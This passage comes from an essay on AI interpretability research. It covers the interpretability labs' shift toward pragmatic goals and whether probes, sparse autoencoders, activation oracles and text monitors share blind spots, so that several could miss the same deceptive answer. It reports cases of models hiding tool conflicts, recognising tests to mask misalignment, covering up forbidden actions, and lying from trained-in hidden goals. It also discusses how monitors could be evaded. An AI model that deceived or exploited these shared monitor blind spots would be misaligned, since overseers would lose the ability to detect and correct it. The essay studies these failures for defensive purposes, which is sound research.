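None of these methods shows how the model gets from one activation to the next. In one of Anthropic's audits, for example, Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem, but the tool was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To test this, the researchers made an attribution graph from SAE features. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", computed before the tool call, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

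Here the researchers got their hypothesis from the NLA and used decomposition to find the mechanism. Without decomposition, they could still have varied the prompt or searched the training data, as they did for the Russian answers, but they would not have had an explanation of which number determined the model's answer and why. This case doesn't settle how often the two kinds of method share errors.

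Researchers would also lose the hope of a complete inventory, which oracles cannot provide, as Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the oracle work. NLAs describe things that nobody asked about, but only what fits in a few paragraphs. An NLA also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so using one to monitor everything a model does would take an impractical amount of compute. Probes and the Jacobian lens need much less.

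### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The two laboratories best known for decomposition have moved away from it as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team replaced the goal of complete reverse engineering with work on specific safety problems. It wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that stands in for the real goal, and it tries the simplest methods first.

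In their main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, its misalignment rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the best vector from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them. The team's own SAE probes had also given disappointing results.

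Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious interpretability work has made less progress than they hoped and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long reasoning and tool use. They also name technical obstacles, including superposition (especially across layers), dictionary reconstruction error, which shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair, which makes the results of interventions unreliable.

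Only some of this counts against the premises. Superposition is one of the premises, so calling it an obstacle assumes it is true. Self-repair does count against locality, and the persistent error may count against sparsity. The team does not conclude that decomposition is impossible, and says it cannot rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment. Nanda has been blunter elsewhere. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

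### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current priorities are monitoring for misalignment that a model does not express in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

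He first gives reasons to want results soon. Developers have relied on reading what models write, including their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. These reasons would apply equally if every feature were a direction and every circuit were small.

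Anthropic still uses dictionaries. In June 2026, its researchers presented a new kind of SAE and called SAEs a valuable tool. The description of the Jacobian lens also uses the terminology of sparse features.

Neither laboratory has announced that the premises failed. DeepMind mainly complains that useful results have come slowly, and Anthropic mainly cites urgent needs. Slow results are only weak evidence against the premises, because true premises can still take a lot of work to apply. The experiments on curves, dictionaries and backups are much better evidence than the laboratories' staffing decisions.

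### Why some researchers continue

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on full reverse engineering. There is commercial interest too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research on neurons.

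The best argument for continuing with reverse engineering is that a correct account of a model's mechanism could in principle predict its behavior on inputs nobody has tried. An NLA, an oracle or a lens needs an activation, so someone must first run the model on the relevant input. As testingthewaters recalls, an early paper on transformer circuits expressed the hope that reverse engineering might anticipate safety problems in models that did not yet exist.

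*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach creates bad incentives, because interpretability is expensive and has to compete with cheaper methods that don't examine the model's internals. The research that survives will be whatever wins that competition, whether or not it produces understanding. The post adds that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer's descriptions may contain reasoning that was not in the activation. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but the verdict on NLAs is too harsh, because they helped auditors find a hidden motive that other tools almost always missed.

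In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that planning around near-term impact steers people away from important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right, but neither point helps much in deciding whether a deep theory of neural networks is within reach.

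The two camps could agree on a test, though. Nanda and colleagues accept understanding as a proxy task if it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. Researchers who favour reverse engineering could use a model's weights alone to predict how it will behave on unusual inputs before anyone runs it on them. If those predictions were reliably better than guesses based on the model's past behaviour, this would show that reverse engineering has a benefit that no method for reading activations can provide.

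## Whether the methods would fail together

No interpretability method is reliable enough to use alone, so a safety team would probably combine methods and hope that one catches what the others miss. This works only if they miss different things. But several methods share premises that now look false or doubtful, so they might all overlook the same deceptive answer for the same reason.

### Redundancy and shared causes

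A nuclear plant has several emergency generators so that it can survive the loss of one, but a bad maintenance procedure can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several redundant components because of a shared cause. The cause might be a common design, manufacturer, environment or way of testing.

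Under the NRC's approach, analysts studying a machine failure look past individual parts to the practice that led to the fault. A successful test of the backup machines doesn't lower the estimated potential for a common-cause failure, although plant operators often try to show that the backups passed a test afterwards or contain different parts. An SAE and a transcoder also have different parts, and both may pass their usual tests, but both assume that a few separate directions describe what the network represents.

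The classic software experiment on this problem is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then having the finished programs vote on each answer. This assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. To test this assumption, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

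Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all occurred in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

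However, programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same tests. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail. Another mistake was to forget that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This made one program fail on 231 tests and a second program fail on 37 of those same tests.

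Knight and Leveson suggest two reasons for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Both could apply to interpretability. Researchers fix the errors that their tests reveal, but a test often relies on the same premise as the method. For example, checking an SAE entry's label only on texts where the entry is active cannot reveal absorption.

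### What a shared premise costs

Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of a model's deceptive answers, and a safety team investigates every answer that any of them flags. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the deceptive answers go unflagged.

Now suppose that all three rely on a premise that is false for 5% of the deceptive answers, and that they miss every one of those. This accounts for half of each detector's misses. On the remaining 95% of answers, each detector independently misses 5 in 95. The share that all three miss is

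0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)³ ≈ 0.0501.

All three detectors miss about 5% of answers together, fifty times the rate expected if their misses were independent. Adding a fourth detector that relies on the same premise would leave that rate at 5%. Adding one that misses 20% of answers, independently of the others, would lower it to 1%, even though that detector has the highest individual miss rate of the four.

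Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that are shared β. The beta-factor model, one of several covered in Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, is built around this fraction. In the example β is one half, but even if only 1% of each detector's misses came from the shared premise, the joint rate would double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The 5% figure is based on the assumption that a false premise makes every detector fail every time, but the mistake about cosines shows that this may not happen. Suppose instead that the premise is false for 10% of deceptive answers and that each detector independently misses half of those. The premise still accounts for half of each detector's misses, but only about 1.3% of deceptive answers are now missed by all three detectors. Predicting joint failures therefore requires knowing which premises the methods share and how often a false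 premise makes them fail on the same cases.

### The premises after seven cases

The evidence bears on five specific versions of the original premises. Two concern linear representation, and the others concern sparsity, locality and the existence of one correct decomposition. For each version, the table summarizes the evidence and shows which uses of each method depend on that version.

| | Every feature is one separate direction | A direction means the same at every strength and in every context | A sum of sparse features gives the whole activation | Removing the parts found removes the behaviour | Only one division is correct |
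|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Ruled out by the character-count curve | Ruled out as a general rule: Hewitt's vectors (strength), Gemma's reversed factuality readings (context) | In doubt: SAEs leave a constant residue | Ruled out as a general rule: other heads and neurons take over | In doubt: dictionaries vary with the seed, and several circuits fit one toy network |
| Probe | No | Context, on new kinds of text | No | No | No |
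| Steering vector | Only for moving along a curve | Yes | No | No | No |
| SAE as a source of clues | No | Context, for its labels | No | No | No |
| SAE as an inventory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transcoder graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for deleting a behaviour | Yes |
| Circuit of heads and MLPs | No | No | No | Yes, when ablation finds the parts | Only for "the" circuit |
| Parameter decomposition | If each part reads and writes one direction | No | No, but it assumes sparse weights | Only for deleting a behaviour | Yes |
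| Neuron descriptions | No | Context | No | Only for deleting a behaviour | No |
| Natural language autoencoder | No | Strength, because it discards length | No | No | No |
| Activation oracle | No | Only when it reads a difference of activations | No | No | No |
| Jacobian lens | One direction per word | Yes | Only for listing the concepts present | No | No |

SAE inventories, transcoder graphs and circuits built from dictionary features would all lose support if their shared assumptions failed. If an inventory has no entry for deception and a graph built from the same dictionary shows no deceptive step, the graph adds almost no evidence beyond the inventory, so a safety team should count the two as one check.

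More methods depend on the premise of fixed meanings than on any other. A probe for lying, an SAE entry labelled "deception" and a neuron's description could all be wrong in the same long role-play. A failure of this premise is the most plausible shared cause of missed findings, but the experiment on Gemma tested only probes and a steering direction, so it didn't compare all of these methods on the same conversations.

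Backup is a separate problem that can hide a component from an analyst who ablates heads one at a time, but it doesn't stop a probe from reading the information the component supplies. A probe and a circuit of whole heads therefore have little in common in the table. A probe also has little in common with parameter decomposition, which is applied to weights.

Natural language autoencoders and oracles rely on very few of these premises, but the language models they use to interpret activations can add knowledge of their own. Both methods could therefore produce the same plausible explanation from information that is not in the activation. This would be a common-cause failure unrelated to linearity or sparsity.

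Most of these methods also read the same activations. If a model gives a false answer out of habit, without representing it as false at the token and layer they read, none of them can detect the lie there, whichever dictionary or probe they use.

The table omits the dispute over neurons because its outcome would not make several methods fail together. Clean neurons would make some dictionaries unnecessary, but they would not make existing probes and circuits wrong. The table also omits the experiments on random networks because they concern the standard of evidence and the risk of false findings, not a premise about how trained networks work.

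### Reporting what is not there

Methods can fail together by all reporting structure that does not exist or by all missing structure that does. A method may be prone to only one of these errors, and each calls for a different way of combining methods. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends acting on a warning from either of two monitors when their misses differ, and requiring both to agree when their false alarms differ. Its example combines SAE features with a hand-written rule for finding the person who receives an object in a sentence. Requiring agreement removed the SAE monitor's false alarms without causing any misses. However, the rule suited the test sentences, so this result is little evidence of how well such a combination would work elsewhere.

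Requiring detectors to agree usually increases the number of deceptive answers missed. If three detectors each miss 10% of deceptive answers independently, a team that acts only when all three agree will miss 27%. And if the false alarms have a common cause, the team will miss more deceptive answers without avoiding many false alarms.

Probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced false findings on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes most such problems to two causes. One is underspecification, where many predictive models fit the same data equally well. It mainly affects probes, saliency maps and SAEs, and the remedy is to restrict the explanations researchers allow. The other is overdetermination, where several mechanisms in the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation, circuit searches and causal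 abstraction, and the remedy is to test more kinds of intervention.

If this is right, agreement between a probe and a circuit search should be better evidence than agreement between a probe and an SAE. But any of these methods can pick up input words that remain detectable even in an untrained network, so the same word could mislead both a probe and a circuit search.

Existing results show that each method can produce false findings, but they don't show that the methods produce them together. Researchers tested probes on an untrained BERT, SAEs and causal abstraction on Pythia, and circuit searches on toy networks. Measuring how correlated the methods' false findings are would require using every method to investigate the same question on the same set of random networks. This would take fairly little compute, since the networks need no training.

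### Missing the same thing

Missed findings matter more for safety, but there is less evidence about them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to a toolkit of ordinary classifiers did not improve its performance across 113 tasks. We would expect this if both kinds of probe missed the same examples, but it is weak evidence because their test picks one method for each task. If an SAE probe caught five examples that logistic regression missed, but missed six that logistic regression caught, the test would pick logistic regression and the result would not reflect those five examples.

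Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, came closer to measuring overlap. At OpenAI, they used a version of GPT-4o for four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, identifying wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They asked the model whether a passage contained, say, harassment, and recorded how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". They also trained a linear probe on the model's activations after the same question. A classifier trained on both scores did about as well as the better score alone.

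So the weaker signal added almost nothing to the stronger one. On the factual questions, every type of probe did much better than the model's own answers. The probes' misses may all have been among the model's, as the 37 tests were among the 231. If so, a team that relied on asking the model would gain a lot by adding a probe, but a team that already had the probe would gain nothing by also asking.

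The two signals were also unusually close, since both came from the same model as it processed the same question, and the probe read an activation that later layers used to compute the answer. A different model reading the passage might have made different mistakes. Tillman and Mossing also found that the benefits of asking the question and of using an SAE were not substantially additive.

The monitoring question itself can also make both methods fail together. If a model has learned to protect deceptive outputs, the question could prompt it to hide the problem, which might corrupt both its answer and the activations that the probe reads. A probe that reads only the original passage avoids this risk.

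A study from the UK AI Security Institute offers another sign that different methods may miss the same things. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to lie and checked in the models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities got much worse when the lying came from training. This simultaneous drop suggests a common cause, though an average drop does not show that the detectors missed the same lies.

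Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in a setting with hidden goals, but Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report in *Telling FIBS* that their own probes work well there. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds. The largest type of probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers, and it does not assume that a concept lies along one direction. In tests on hidden sabotage, more training data and larger probes both helped. The earlier failure may therefore have come from narrow training data or overly simple probes rather than from a lack of information in the activations.

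Other blind spots are harder to remove. Anthropic researchers note on the company's Alignment Science blog that a lie detector scores only assertions, while a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. A set of lie detectors would all miss this kind of concealment, even if their methods had nothing in common.

No published study appears to run probes, SAEs and other methods for reading activations on the same model and report case by case which errors they share. Most comparisons report an average score for each method. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim ask a better question, which is how much access to a model's activations adds to monitoring its text. But an average gain still does not show how many misses the two kinds of monitoring share, or why.

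### Seven alignment techniques

The broadest analysis of shared failures is a theoretical paper, Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which checks seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people or other AI systems, and these three share almost all their weaknesses. They could all fail, for example, if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three is risky. They also conclude that a new technique with different weaknesses may be worth more than a slightly more reliable one with the same weaknesses, which the arithmetic of the fourth detector supports.

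The only interpretability method in their table is representation engineering, which finds directions for concepts such as honesty and uses them to change a model's behaviour. They mark it as vulnerable to early deception and to dangerous generalisation from alignment training, but not to the other five conditions. Their discussion mentions only early deception. This omission matters because they recommend combining representation engineering with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Their table marks debate as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation too, so the two methods would still share a weakness.

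A single row cannot show whether interpretability methods fail together. Dung and Mai say in their introduction that representation engineering might fail if important behaviours have no stable internal representation, but do not include this among their seven conditions. A table that included it and gave each interpretability method its own row would show probes, steering vectors and SAE labels as all vulnerable to it, and circuits of whole attention heads as less vulnerable.

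They are probably also too optimistic in expecting representation engineering to keep working at any level of capability. They expect this because they think it detects the circuits that drive a behaviour, but it finds directions, which may not belong to those circuits. In the Gemma experiment, the direction for factuality reversed more strongly in the larger models, which is a reason for doubt, although three models from one family don't establish a trend.

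### Does interpretability add an independent signal?

Neel Nanda has argued that interpretability should be one of several imperfect safeguards used together. He doesn't expect it to be highly reliable by itself, but he thinks it can complement black-box checks, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, because its errors should be largely unrelated to theirs.

A monitor that reads a model's text does not assume that features are directions, that dictionaries are complete or that circuits have no backup. If any of these premises is false, interpretability methods may fail, but the text monitor is unaffected. However, a model can mislead the text monitor by writing whatever makes the model look safe.

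Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the clearest example of a signal that text cannot supply. Two models deny having a hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a text monitor cannot tell the lie from the honest denial. The probe ranked lies above honest denials 99.5% of the time, and at one threshold it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The two models had different training, so a probe could in principle have detected which model was answering instead of whether it was lying. But in a related test, probes could distinguish a model's real hidden goal from other goals, with a score of up to 99.7%.

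The GPT-4o result counts only slightly against Nanda's view, because the "black-box" signal came from the same model the probe was reading. The size of the benefit on realistic tasks is unknown. In tests where AI agents secretly pursued a side task, the best probes scored 98.7% and the best text monitor without access to the agents' reasoning scored 97.7%. These scores don't show whether the two detectors missed the same cases or different ones.

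Interpretability can add one signal that is largely independent of text monitoring, as Nanda argues, but the table shows that five interpretability methods won't necessarily add five. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. A safety team could do the same by combining a text monitor, a probe trained on varied conversations and a method that examines weights, instead of three tools that use the same dictionary.

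Even then, all three could fail from a shared cause that the table doesn't list. For example, if researchers develop both a probe and a text monitor on tests that the model recognises as tests, both may fail on real deception for that reason.

### An experiment on shared misses

To measure the correlation directly, researchers would need many answers for which they know the truth. They could train models to have hidden goals or false cover stories and verify the models' beliefs, as Cooney and colleagues did. Separate teams would then build a linear probe, an SAE probe, a natural language autoencoder, an oracle and a text monitor for the same models. The teams would need different training texts, because shared texts could themselves cause the detectors to fail together. Each team would set its detector's threshold to flag 1% of honest answers, and the researchers would record which deceptive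 answers each detector misses.

They could then compare the number of joint misses with the number that independence predicts, as Knight and Leveson did. A surplus could come from a shared premise, but it could also arise because some lies are harder to detect than others. Suppose half the answers are easy and each detector misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each detector misses 18%. Every detector then misses 10% overall, and the joint misses exceed the prediction even if the detectors share no premise. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 deceptive answers.

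| Cause of the misses | Missed by two given detectors | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 |
| Half of the answers are harder | 164 | 29 |
| A premise is false for 5% of answers | 526 | 501 |

The methods might miss the same things because the task is hard or because they share a premise. To find out which, the researchers could vary whether the premise holds. They would train pairs of networks that behave alike but store the relevant information differently, one along a fixed direction and the other on a curve or in a direction whose meaning changes with context. If the table of premises is right, joint misses should rise in the second network, but only among the methods that depend on the premise. The researchers would start with small networks, because nobody yet knows how to reliably control how a large language model stores a concept. They could also run the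 same detectors on randomised networks and on models with nothing hidden in them, to measure how often the methods report the same false findings.

Some of the data may already exist. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a 2026 lie-detection contest with separate leaderboards for black-box and white-box methods. If the two tracks used the same answers, the organisers could compare the teams' misses without training new detectors.

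No experiment of this kind can establish that joint misses are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is very low. If three detectors have no joint misses on 3,000 deceptive answers, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. To show it is below one in a million, they would need about three million deceptive answers, all of the kind the detectors will be used on.
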